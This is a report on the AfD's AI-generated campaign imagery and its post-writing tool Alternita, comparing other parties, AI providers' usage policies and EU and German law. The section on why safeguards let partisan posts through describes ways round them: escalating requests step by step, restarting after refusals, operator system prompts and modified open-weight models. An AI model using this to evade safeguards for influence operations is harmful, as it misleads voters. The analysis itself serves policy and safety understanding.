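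Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that works on elections and democracy, studied what 957 official AfD profiles and pages posted on Facebook between 1 December 2024 and 17 February 2025. These accounts ranged from the national party to its municipal branches and published about 53,000 posts, or roughly 670 a day. The organisation used a research tool from Facebook's owner, Meta. The tool allows downloads only from larger or verified accounts, so the organisation could analyse only 13,597 posts statistically and had to search and read the rest on screen.

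Its researchers found AI pictures at every level of the party but didn't count them. Some were harmless, such as the AfD coffee cups that county branches posted to wish their followers a good morning. But the Brandenburg branch posted a crude deepfake (a generated or altered recording of a real person) in which Friedrich Merz, the leader of the conservative CDU, boasted of having "invented illegal mass immigration". After a two-year-old from an immigrant family was killed in a knife attack in Aschaffenburg, the AfD politician Björn Höcke shared a generated picture of a dark-skinned man looming behind three light-haired children.

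About 70% of the downloadable posts promoted the party and its candidates, and about 7% attacked opponents directly. More than 7% were hostile, however, because the organisation counted some hostile posts as promotion. One was a video from Alice Weidel's page that cuts between two software-generated scenes, from warmly lit children and dancing young women to a grey column of male refugees.

The organisation's findings show that the AfD already had a way to spread a common line and look, and no shortage of posts, before it had Alternita. Accounts at all levels of the party often posted the same AI pictures with the same slogans. Facebook was only part of the party's output. CeMAS, a Berlin research centre on extremism and conspiracy theories, counted some 44,000 AfD posts on X and 5,700 videos on TikTok between November 2024 and February 2025.

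The most recent official example is the 2026 campaign in Saxony-Anhalt, which had a very different tone. The party presented its posters there in early June, a month before Correctiv's report. Lead candidate Ulrich Siegmund said that AI had generated or edited the great majority of the pictures, according to *AfD-Wahlkampagne* (2026), a dpa report in Die Zeit. The pictures showed landscapes that could be found almost anywhere in the state, and a sunrise that stood for a new beginning. The state party alone planned to hang nearly 50,000 posters.

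Siegmund's statement is the only evidence for the proportion, and "edited with AI" could mean anything from inventing a valley to brightening the sky. But he volunteered this at a press event, so he evidently doesn't expect it to lose him votes. The posters also show that the AfD uses AI for more than making people angry. It presumably chooses gentle pictures for lamp posts, where everyone sees them, and harsher ones for followers who already agree with it.

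### Supporters, anonymous channels and foreign campaigns

Much of the AI material that praises the AfD comes from accounts the party doesn't run. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found 102 AI-generated far-right music videos and three influencer accounts for invented young women. One of the women, "Larissa Wagner", supposedly became an intern at the far-right magazine Compact. The accounts attracted few genuine reactions, and other users often pointed out that the women weren't real.

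AfD politicians ask followers to download their videos and upload them again, which keeps a video available if a network removes the original. A clip on a private account may therefore be the party's work, a fan's work or a fan's edit of the party's work.

Responsibility is even harder to establish when the account is anonymous. *Vier Facebook-Seiten verwalten 21 Gruppen mit AfD-Bezug* (2026), published by the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama about six weeks before the Saxony-Anhalt election, describes four Facebook pages that controlled 21 political groups. The pages had no profile pictures or content of their own. The groups had 662,196 memberships in total, counting people once for each group they belonged to. Cover accounts and AI posts supported the network, and the groups close to the AfD grew fastest. That growth would suit the party, but it doesn't show that the party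 was behind the network.

Before the same election, AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube spread an invented story that the established parties might rig the postal vote to cheat the AfD of victory. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) reported that many such videos openly promoted the AfD, and that it was often unclear who made them or whether the makers cared about politics. Advertising money is a plausible motive, since channel owners can earn from views whoever wins the election. Thousands of German-language disinformation videos had appeared on YouTube the year before, with hundreds of millions of views in total.

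Some operations came from abroad. CeMAS identified at least four Russian influence campaigns before the federal election of February 2025. These campaigns supported the AfD and spread claims of electoral fraud, using AI-manipulated videos, fake news sites and coordinated fake accounts. In the last week before the election, researchers also found a network of more than 700 fake accounts that spread pro-Russian messages with AI-generated pictures of Merz, as Thomas Escritt reported for Reuters.

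Nobody has linked Alternita to any of this. A similar style would be poor evidence of a link, because a YouTube channel owner or a foreign agency can use the same or very similar commercial models. Such operators would also gain little from access to the platform, since they can write their own instructions to a model and don't need the party's templates.

### AI in other German parties

The best comparison between the parties comes from *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined all 1,868 images that the main German parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the 2025 federal election, and judged 68 of them, just under 4%, to be AI-generated.

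| Instagram accounts | AI-generated images |
|---|---|
| AfD | 39 |
| Jusos (youth organisation of the centre-left SPD) | 13 |
| CSU (the CDU's sister party in Bavaria) | 8 |
| BSW (Sahra Wagenknecht's party) | 3 |
| Linksjugend (youth organisation of the Left) | 2 |
| Other parties | 3 |

AI-generated images made up about half of everything the AfD posted. This implies that its 39 AI-generated images came from a total of only about 80, so a few more or fewer would change the share noticeably. The share is much higher than the 19% that the ISD researchers found on Instagram in mid-2024. The AfD may well have increased its use of AI for the federal campaign, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one team counted images, the other counted posts, and they used different criteria.

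Geise and colleagues had hoped to confirm their judgements with two detection programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, one program gave the suspected images a median score of 0.77 and the other gave them 0.02, so the researchers relied on their own judgement. They recognised most of the images by visible mistakes, above all unnatural textures. This method could have exaggerated the AfD's lead, because a party with better software, or with a designer who corrects the mistakes, would seem to use less AI than it does.

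Other parties also used AI for ordinary campaigning. In one picture, the Jusos promised punctual public transport everywhere, but the bench in it changed from yellow plastic to brown wood halfway along. A voter who noticed this might find it silly but would hardly feel threatened.

None of the 68 images had an AI label. In December 2024 the SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP and Left signed a fairness agreement for the campaign, promising not to use deepfakes to attribute false statements to opponents and to be open about AI-generated material. The CSU's eight unlabelled images look like a breach of at least the spirit of that promise. It is less clear whether the agreement bound youth organisations such as the Jusos. The AfD didn't sign the agreement, so it broke no such promise by leaving its own images unlabelled.

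There is much less evidence about AI-written text, but members of at least one other party had a writing tool before Alternita became known. Volunteers from the Greens developed the Grünerator, a web application that drafts social media posts, press releases and motions for party members and makes graphics in the party's design. Its described functions are much the same as Alternita's. A party can have respectable reasons for wanting such a tool, since local Green and AfD branches are equally short of press officers.

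The AfD's leadership reportedly controls Alternita, while the Grünerator grew out of volunteer work. Correctiv's journalists also got Alternita to write extreme posts. A fair test would give both tools the same article on migration and ask each to sharpen it in the same ways. The Grünerator might refuse, or it might write something nasty about a political opponent. Without such a test, it would be unfair to assume that only the AfD's tool can produce rage bait.

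### Does the AfD have fewer scruples?

Stephanie Geise, who led the Instagram study, believes that parties and other actors on the right-wing fringe have fewer qualms about using any means of communication, even ethically questionable ones. Her view appears in *Rechte KI-generierte Inhalte in Politik und Wahlkampf* (2026), a notice from ZeMKI, her research centre at the University of Bremen. According to the notice, other parties benefit less from AI partly because they keep to ethical principles.

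Her own figures support this only in part. The AfD did use far more AI images than any other party, with 39 of the 53 on the parties' main accounts. But if the other parties had held back out of principle, one would expect them to have labelled the few they published, and none of them did. The AfD also didn't stand out for images that the coders classed mainly as negative stereotypes. They found two from the AfD, one from the CSU and one from the BSW, too few to show anything about the parties' ethics.

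How often a party uses AI is a poor measure of its scruples. The AfD may have adopted the technology faster, as it did with TikTok. It may also have had more use for it, because a party that wants to show a peaceful past or a frightening future can't photograph either. The AfD may also struggle to find ordinary people willing to appear on its posters, which would help explain why it in particular published so many portraits of invented citizens.

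The party's use of AI is better evidence for Geise's view. One branch received an order over a video about threatening dark-skinned men and showed little hesitation in publishing another within days. Höcke showed as little hesitation in sharing the picture after Aschaffenburg. The unlabelled images, however, count equally against all the parties.

ZeMKI's notice also mentions a much larger count by Simon Kruschinski, a researcher at the GESIS institute in Cologne, who examined about 69,000 posts from 5,000 accounts. According to the notice, 7% of the posts came from AfD accounts. This figure is weak evidence of how the AfD compares with other parties, because the notice doesn't make clear what kinds of accounts he included, and any party would have a small share in a sample full of private users. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the Instagram figures, in which the AfD accounts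 for more than half of the AI images.

### Similar uses abroad

The AfD's pictures closely resemble those of other European parties. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, gives examples from several countries in *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. In July 2023, more than a year before the Brandenburg videos, the Polish politician Dariusz Matecki posted AI-generated scenes of imagined disasters under a future Donald Tusk government. Éric Zemmour posted similar scenes in France in 2024, showing the supposed results of Emmanuel Macron's presidency.

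Italy's League went further, illustrating news stories about crimes by migrants or Muslims with AI-generated pictures of the people involved. It often pixelated the faces as if to protect real people's privacy, which made the pictures look like real photographs. Opposition parties complained to the Italian communications regulator in April 2025, and the League replied that its pictures were based on facts.

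EDMO's study focused on the far right, so its examples can't show how often other parties do the same. The examples are also all pictures and videos. The closest foreign parallel to Alternita's text function is Pemilu.AI, an application that a political consultant offered to candidates in Indonesia before the elections of February 2024. It used OpenAI's models to write speeches, slogans and social media posts for a particular constituency. However, it was a commercial service, not a tool run by a party for its own members.

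### A shared tool for members

Alternita is new mainly compared with the AfD's own earlier methods. Until 2026, as far as outsiders know, a few people made the party's AI material and many accounts shared it. Some of these people worked for politicians or party branches, and others were contractors. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas report that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found the AfD often used Tannwald Media, an agency owned by the far-right activist Alexander Kleine, for AI-generated content. An agency can make a striking picture about national immigration policy, but it won't make one about a local issue such as the closure of a swimming pool in a town of 4,000 people.

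With Alternita, a member in that town could have a post about the pool within hours. The party could already unify its message by sending everyone the same picture, and its larger accounts already published quickly. A tool for all members could help them post quickly and with a unified message on local subjects that headquarters doesn't know about.

Alternita could also make the party's coordination harder to see. Democracy Reporting International could tell that accounts were sharing material because the pictures were identical. If two hundred members each ask Alternita for a post about the same crime, they may get differently worded texts with the same message. Readers could easily mistake these for independent opinions, at least where members leave out the party's logo.

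All of this depends on whether members use the tool, and they may not. Many local politicians like writing their own posts, and others would rather keep sharing Weidel's. If members did use it, the change would probably appear first on the AfD's municipal Facebook pages, as more posts about local news and fewer copied pictures. Democracy Reporting International's material from the winter of 2024–25 would provide a baseline. But only 12 of the 513 municipal pages it identified were large enough for their posts to be downloaded, so somebody would have to read most of the others by hand.

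## Do the AI companies' rules forbid this use, and why did their models comply?

OpenAI's rules forbid a tool like Alternita even if its users only ask for mild posts about taxes. Anthropic and Google let parties use their models to write campaign material and forbid only certain content, mainly hateful or deceptive posts. Most of the posts Correctiv described would therefore have broken the rules if an OpenAI model wrote them, but might not have if Claude or Gemini did.

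Each company publishes its rules in a usage policy, which customers accept when they open an account. Breaking the policy is a breach of contract, not a crime, and the usual penalty is losing access to the models.

### OpenAI: no campaign messages at scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025, which still applied in July 2026, ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, but don't define campaigning. An OpenAI help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines it as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether openly or by implication. The article gives social media posts as an example and applies the ban to every user, not only official campaigns. The ban also covers connecting campaign messages to other companies' distribution tools, which would matter if Alternita publishes to Alice Weidel's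 channels. OpenAI had not changed these rules by the end of August.

Parties may still use the models for internal memos, research summaries and event planning, and to draft speeches and talking points that a person will deliver. An AfD candidate may therefore ask ChatGPT for a speech attacking the government's tax policy, but the party's platform isn't allowed to turn the same argument into posts for its members.

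OpenAI doesn't define "scaled", so a member who asks for a single post might not break the rule. But the help article tells campaigns to check whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale. A platform that writes posts for any member who uploads an article is such a workflow.

OpenAI's reasons for the ban have changed a little. Before the 2024 elections, the company said it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. In its current help article, it says the ban gives the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It confirmed the ban in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*.

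OpenAI is less specific about hateful content. Its *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since 20 November, bans threats, harassment, defamation and "hate-based violence", but has no general ban on demeaning a group of people. Its list of recent changes doesn't mention hate or campaigning, so the July version probably had the same rules on both. OpenAI also bans impersonation, fake endorsements and fake comments, but doesn't require an AI label on an ordinary post.

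OpenAI used to check customers' applications before launch. In February 2021 it clarified that it didn't permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, so it would have rejected a product like Alternita whatever its politics. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and it has since relied on monitoring. The November 2026 version of its rules requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for businesses that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. Alternita wouldn't need approval for using a model to power its features, though a reseller that supplied it with access to the model might.

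### Anthropic: campaigning allowed since September 2025

Anthropic once had the broadest ban of the three companies. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade customers to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, so every party post Alternita wrote with Claude would have broken the rules, even one in favour of a cycle path. Anthropic lifted this ban on 15 September 2025, less than ten months before Correctiv's report. It explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the ban had also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept its bans on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

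Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans promoting hateful behaviour, or discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, national origin and sexual orientation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The 2024 version had nearly the same wording, so these bans almost certainly applied in July too.

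Anthropic also forbids material support for organisations associated with violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. This is the only rule from any of the three companies that might exclude the AfD itself and not just some of its posts. Someone applying the rule could cite the intelligence service's classification of the party's Saxony-Anhalt branch as right-wing extremist. But "associated with hateful behaviour" is vague, and a company that read it broadly would have to drop many customers worldwide.

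Anthropic forbids customers from spreading misleading information about candidates, parties or policies, concealing who is behind a political message, or distributing content through seemingly independent accounts to hide its common source. The ban on misleading information could affect rage bait more than the ban on hate does. For example, the second of the invented posts about the number 12 bus contains nothing hateful, but it would probably break the ban on misleading information because it claims without evidence that nobody had asked the passengers.

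Anthropic's policy requires a notice about AI when a chatbot talks directly to the public, but not on a post that a person publishes. The 2024 policy was stricter and required human review and disclosure from customers who automatically generated and published media content. The current list of high-risk uses no longer includes such publishing.

Anthropic's rules apply to developers, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and people who use the finished application. An AfD member writing a post would be subject to them without having seen them. Anthropic also bars banned customers from returning through another account, so the operators would break the rules again if they reconnected under someone else's name.

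### Google: hate and deception, but no campaign ban

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule against political campaigning. It was last changed in December 2024 and was still in use in August 2026. According to a summary in Search Engine Journal, it bans hate speech, harassment, incitement to violence, undisclosed impersonation and misrepresenting where content came from.

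According to ConductAtlas, Google forbids deceiving people by presenting AI-generated content as the work of a human alone. This is narrower than a requirement to label AI content. A member who publishes an Alternita post without comment probably doesn't break the rule, but would break it by telling a suspicious reader "I wrote every word myself". Google also bans false claims about elections, and it can make exceptions for purposes such as education or art.

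Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and forbid them to bypass the built-in protections. Alternita's developers may therefore have partly controlled how strictly Google's filters screened AfD members' requests, but nobody has reported which settings they chose.

### Three posts under three policies

Suppose Alternita's users ask for three posts. The first praises the AfD's plans for lower taxes. The second demands that the government deport every rejected asylum seeker and calls its current policy a betrayal. The third describes the followers of a religion as vermin.

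| Post | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes | Forbidden as campaign messaging | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harsh but lawful post on migration | Forbidden as campaign messaging | Allowed unless it misleads or promotes discrimination | Allowed unless it is hate speech or deceives |
| Followers of a religion as vermin | Forbidden as campaign messaging; less clearly forbidden as hate | Forbidden as hateful | Forbidden as hate speech |

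OpenAI's campaign rule treats the tax post and the vermin post alike, because it depends on the purpose and scale of the messages. If a private person rather than the party asked for the vermin post, the request would clearly break Anthropic's and Google's rules, but it would break OpenAI's listed rules only if the post counted as harassment, a threat or support for violence.

The outputs from Correctiv's tests are harder to judge than these examples, and reasonable reviewers might well disagree about them. The demand for "comprehensive remigration" promotes discrimination, which Anthropic forbids, if it includes German citizens with immigrant grandparents. It probably doesn't if it means only people with no right to stay, but the post doesn't specify who is meant. The warning of a "rainbow dictatorship" attacks a political movement on its face, but a reviewer could also read it as a conspiracy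 story aimed at queer people, which Anthropic also forbids.

None of the policies mentions rage bait. OpenAI and Anthropic do ban manipulating people, but making readers angry about something true is ordinary politics, and it would be odd to call it manipulation.

### Why the safeguards let partisan posts through

The model can refuse a request, an automatic filter can block the request or the answer, and the model's provider can examine the customer's account and restrict it. Each of these can catch an openly hateful post, but they are much worse at catching a partisan one, even where the provider's rules forbid it.

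Developers train models by rewarding them for declining harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones, so the models learn roughly which requests to refuse. Sharp political opinion is lawful speech, and models mostly treat requests for it as legitimate. Anthropic also trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, which Claude would fail to do if it wrote posts for the SPD but refused the same request from the AfD.

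OpenAI's rule is especially hard for a model to apply. The same sixty words can be a permitted talking point or a forbidden post, depending on what the user does with them. A single request also doesn't show whether one person or two thousand people are making such requests. The standing instructions may contain a hint, such as the party's name, but so would those of an application for writing speeches.

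Gradual requests for sharper wording make refusal less likely still, because every step looks small compared with the previous draft.

Automatic filters are usually separate programs, called classifiers, that score a text for signs of hate, violence or fraud. They easily detect slurs and threats, but the phrase "citizenship moratorium" contains neither and could come from a newspaper report. Stricter filters would catch more, but they would also block journalists quoting a hateful speech and charities replying to one. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, five million such conversations a day would produce 5,000 false alarms.

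Only a review of the whole account would show the scale of a campaign. A reviewer of Alternita's account could see the same party instructions attached to request after request, which would be fairly conclusive evidence of a campaign. Google uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, and OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor their customers. But these companies have many customers and tend to examine an account when something draws attention to it. Access through a reseller would make such a review harder.

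OpenAI may have had a better way to find such accounts. Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported in 2023 that the company was working on a classifier to flag political uses of ChatGPT. If OpenAI finished that classifier and runs it on API traffic, it should have flagged Alternita's requests. It is unclear whether either is true.

Ellerton argued that the case shows how customers can bypass the AI companies' security barriers by building the models into other platforms. This is partly right. On its own website, Anthropic uses a system prompt to tell Claude to be politically neutral in every conversation. Developers of outside applications write their own system prompts and can ask for partisan posts. But an application built on the API is still subject to the model's trained refusals and the provider's right to monitor its account. For most of the reported posts, there may have been no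 barrier to bypass, at least at Anthropic and Google, which allow campaign material.

### How often the models comply

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, reports a test using 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every harmful request and helped with every legitimate one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded correctly in 99.8% of cases, making about one mistake in 600.

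This near-perfect score partly explains why Alternita worked. The test treated requests for campaign content as legitimate, so a model had to fulfil them to score this well. Claude's willingness to write an AfD post on taxes would therefore be intended behaviour, not a failure of its safeguards.

The models did less well in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated influence operations, in which somebody tries step by step to get help with fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. The announcement doesn't give the number of conversations, so it's hard to tell whether the difference between the models is due to chance. With a failure rate of 6 to 10%, an operator willing to start again after each refusal could still get help.

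Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting along the way. With the safeguards on, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in practice. The refusals therefore depend on the safeguards, which would matter if the AfD switched to an open-weight model that somebody had modified to refuse less.

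These figures are weak evidence of how Claude handles a request for a post that demeans immigrants, because Anthropic itself decided which requests were harmful, and its examples of harmful requests concern misinformation. The announcement also doesn't mention any test with a system prompt that tells the model to write for a particular party, which is presumably how Alternita works.

Before the American election of 2024, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation tested OpenAI's ban by using an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to generate campaign ads tailored to different kinds of voters. It took them about five minutes, the same time that Alternita advertises for a post. They concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing its policy. OpenAI has since replaced its models several times, so the test is weak evidence of what they refuse in 2026, but it is still difficult to recognise a forbidden campaign from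 one request.

The companies' policies are an obstacle for outsiders who want newer figures. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids users to push a model towards harmful outputs without permission. Read strictly, these rules could forbid what Correctiv's journalists did.

### The companies' response

None of the three companies is known to have commented publicly on Alternita or closed an account because of it. Ellerton included no reply from them and ended by asking whether they would enforce their rules. The companies may have answered Correctiv.

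A company can also close an account without announcing it, but the AfD might have publicized a ban itself. Its Brandenburg branch complained of censorship when the media authority objected to one of its videos, and a ban by an American technology company would have suited such a complaint even better. The party is not known to have complained of a ban, which is weak evidence that no company cut it off. But it might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to its dependence on American software.

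In the 2023 case that Futurism described, OpenAI objected when another company advertised ChatGPT for political work. Semafor, which first reported the case, said it was the first known time that OpenAI had policed how others advertised its technology. Alternita's operators also advertised it openly, at least to party members. But Pemilu.AI, the Indonesian application for candidates, reached the market on OpenAI's models despite the ban.

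### An open party tool and covert operations

OpenAI has also repeatedly banned accounts behind covert Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, including in October 2026. These campaigns deceive people about who is speaking, and readers would judge a post differently if they knew a foreign state was behind it.

When a post carries the AfD's logo, readers can see where it comes from, and those who dislike the party can discount it. All three companies' rules forbid campaigns that hide their origin, but only OpenAI's forbid an openly published AfD post on taxes.

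The difference is smaller if members publish Alternita's texts on their private accounts without the logo, because readers could mistake them for independent opinions. But the members are still real people who presumably agree with what they post, and parties have long given their supporters talking points. Anthropic's ban on hiding a common source would apply more clearly if party headquarters ran the accounts itself or told members to conceal where the texts came from. The "bot army" that Markus Beckedahl warned of would be comparable to the covert operations, but nobody has reported that it exists.

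OpenAI's bans of covert accounts therefore set no precedent for cutting off a tool that a party runs openly, but they show that the company can find and remove political users when it looks for them.

### Should the companies cut off the AfD?

OpenAI could close Alternita's account without judging the AfD, because its campaign rule applies to every party. The rule would equally forbid the Greens' Grünerator if it used an OpenAI model. Enforcement would also be fairer to parties that follow the rule, because without it they give up a useful tool that less careful parties keep using.

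Supporters of a cut-off can add that the AfD would lose only a supplier, since its members could still write what they liked and publish it on the same networks. A printer who turns down a leaflet doesn't silence its author, and a company whose model writes the text is more involved in it than a printer is.

The main objection to disabling the AfD's software is that the AfD is a legal party that about a fifth of voters chose in the last federal election. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban it, after hearing evidence and the party's defence. If three American companies had disabled the software in July 2026, they would have intervened in the Saxony-Anhalt campaign without any such procedure, and German voters could not have held them to account for a mistake. As more people write with AI, losing access to it also becomes more like losing a telephone line.

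This objection is less serious if the party could easily replace the models. If a cut-off delayed Alternita by only a few weeks, it would interfere less with the party, but it would also achieve less. The party might even gain from it by presenting itself as a victim.

A ban that applies to all parties can also affect them unevenly. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), a commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Ingo Dachwitz criticised Meta and Google for banning political advertising altogether instead of complying with new EU rules, and argued that their ban helps the AfD. One plausible reason is that a party with a large following has less need to pay for reach. Similarly, a general ban on AI-written posts would most hurt parties without the money or skills to run their own model.

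AI companies have a stronger case for acting against particular content than for excluding the party. A company that objected to posts made from neo-Nazi material could tell the operators to block such sources, and restrict the account only if they refused. Anthropic's policy allows this because it lists warnings and limits on use as well as termination. The party could still use the model to write about other subjects, such as taxes, and the company would have to justify its decision by pointing to specific texts.

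OpenAI would be inconsistent if it did this under its current rule, which also forbids the post on taxes. To be consistent, it would have to enforce the rule against all parties or narrow it, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Outsiders can't currently check whether AI companies treat all parties alike. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026), about American elections, asked AI companies to publish reports on the election-related problems they find on their platforms. Similar reports for Germany would be most useful if they listed how many party tools each company had examined, including those of the AfD's opponents, and what it had done about them.

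## Which laws apply to AI-written party posts in Germany?

No law in Germany forbids parties from using AI to write their posts. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required a visible AI label on some of this material, and since 2 December all systems that generate it have had to add machine-readable marks. The limits on what a post may contain are much older and apply equally to posts people write themselves.

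Markus Beckedahl of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy told Correctiv that the AfD's use of Alternita puts the party in a "legal gray area". Ellerton, who relayed the remark, didn't report which laws Beckedahl had in mind. The description was fair in early July, when the labelling rules were a month away, but it fits less well now.

In *KI und Wahlen*, a study for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation written before the 2025 federal election, Muñoz and Laumann argued that the EU's AI Act is stricter with companies that provide AI systems than with those who use them, which leaves a party that only uses existing programs in a grey area. But according to Correctiv, a company of the AfD's federal executive built Alternita, so the AfD's side probably has a provider's duties as well as a user's.

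### What the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers transparency. It doesn't restrict what people may use AI for, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Article 50 distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority.

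Alternita's operating company is most likely a provider even though it rents its language models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers include anyone who offers a generative application under their own name, even for free, and any organisation that builds one for its own use. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

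A provider must mark the system's text, pictures, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Standard editing, such as correcting spelling, is exempt, and so are systems that don't substantially change the user's material. Turning a news article into a party post changes the article far too much to qualify for either exemption.

The mark can be a note in the file's data or a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the pixels or the choice of words. A sixty-word post has little room for such a pattern, and a member who rewrites two sentences may destroy it. The Act requires the marks to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, so a provider can comply and still produce short texts that nobody can identify as AI-written. The mark also wouldn't name the AfD. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, it concerns how the content was made, not who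 made it.

The duty that voters would notice falls on the deployer, who must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text, unlike a deepfake, needs no label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and it has undergone either human review or editorial control.

This exception probably covers many party posts. A branch that checks its texts and takes responsibility for its page can publish them without a label, however angry they are. The AfD could also argue that campaign posts are meant to persuade people, not inform them. That would work for a bare slogan, but a post made from a news article usually also informs readers about what has happened.

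It can be hard to tell who the deployer is. The European Commission looks at who takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, and it doesn't treat employees acting under instructions as separate deployers. A volunteer who runs a branch's page is in a similar position, so the branch would probably be the deployer. But the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity, and it's unclear whether this covers a member posting on a private account, who isn't paid but is hardly acting purely personally when campaigning for a party. If the exemption applied, posts without the party's logo wouldn't need an AI label, even though their origin is the hardest for readers to see.

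### What was in force in July, and what is in force now

| Rule | During Correctiv's tests | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Not yet | Yes |
| Visible AI label on deepfakes and some texts | Not yet | Yes |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes |
| German rule on automated accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal law and party-finance law | Yes | Yes |
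| High-risk duties for systems meant to influence voting | Not yet | Not before December 2027 |

Correctiv had tested Alternita by early July. An unlabelled post from that time broke no rule in Article 50. The Commission didn't adopt its final guidelines until 20 July.

A week later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the timetable. The visible label still became compulsory on 2 August, but providers whose systems were on the market before that date got until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers of newer systems had to comply at once. Material in circulation before August needs no marks, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the Commission recommends adding them where possible.

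The state elections in September fell within those four months. If Alternita was already on the market when the AfD met in Erfurt, its texts and pictures could lawfully circulate without marks throughout the campaign in Saxony-Anhalt. The party still had to label deepfakes and any public-interest text that nobody had reviewed. The extra time may not have applied to a purely internal tool, because the transitional rule covers systems "placed on the market", and supplying software only to one's own organisation may not qualify.

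Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. The fine for a single unlabelled picture would presumably be far lower.

The Act might restrict Alternita more seriously from 2 December 2027. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence an election or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a canvassing route. Voters do see Alternita's posts, so the platform could well count as high-risk. Its provider would then have to manage risks, keep logs and register the system. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026. The AfD could reply that its software drafts ordinary party communication and that a member decides what to publish. A court that rejected this argument would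 probably have to treat the Greens' Grünerator as high-risk too.

The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. An angry post on Facebook is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Unpaid posts and the duties of social networks

EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It covers messages by or for a political actor and expressly includes in-house work, so a party's own unpaid posts can count as political advertising. Opinions people express in a personal capacity do not count.

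The regulation changes little for an unpaid post, because its labelling and record-keeping duties fall mainly on businesses that sell advertising services, and a network that carries a post for free isn't selling advertising. If a branch paid to show the post to more people, the network would have to disclose who had paid, how much, and for which election. But Meta and Google no longer accept political advertising in the EU, so parties depend more on unpaid posts there.

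If the company behind Alternita charges branches for preparing campaign posts, it could be selling a political advertising service under this regulation. It would then itself have to keep records of what it prepared and for whom.

The Digital Services Act regulates the networks on which the posts appear. They must give users an easy way to report illegal content, decide on those reports carefully and tell the author why they removed a post. They don't have to check every post for violations, but they can be liable for an illegal post if they know about it and leave it online.

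Networks with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act mentions prominent marks on deepfakes as one possible step. A network could also change its recommendations so that posts that provoke anger spread less. This is about as close as EU law comes to regulating rage bait. A network doesn't have to remove a lawful post because it makes people angry, and it must respect freedom of expression when it applies its own rules.

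The Medienstaatsvertrag, a treaty between the German states on media law, contains a rule that applied well before July and is relevant to the "bot army" that Beckedahl warned of. Posts that software creates and sends automatically must carry a notice if the account looks like a person's. This includes prepared messages that software sends later. An unlabelled network of automated accounts posing as ordinary citizens would therefore be illegal even if every post were true and polite. The rule wouldn't normally apply to a member who reads a draft and posts it themselves, or to an account that plainly belongs to the party.

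### Incitement, and who answers for a machine's draft

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to incite hatred against a group, to call for violence or arbitrary measures against it, or to attack its members' human dignity by maliciously degrading them. The offence requires a statement capable of disturbing the public peace. The section protects ethnic and religious groups as well as other parts of the population, which can include queer people. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Separate paragraphs cover denying the Holocaust and glorifying Nazi rule.

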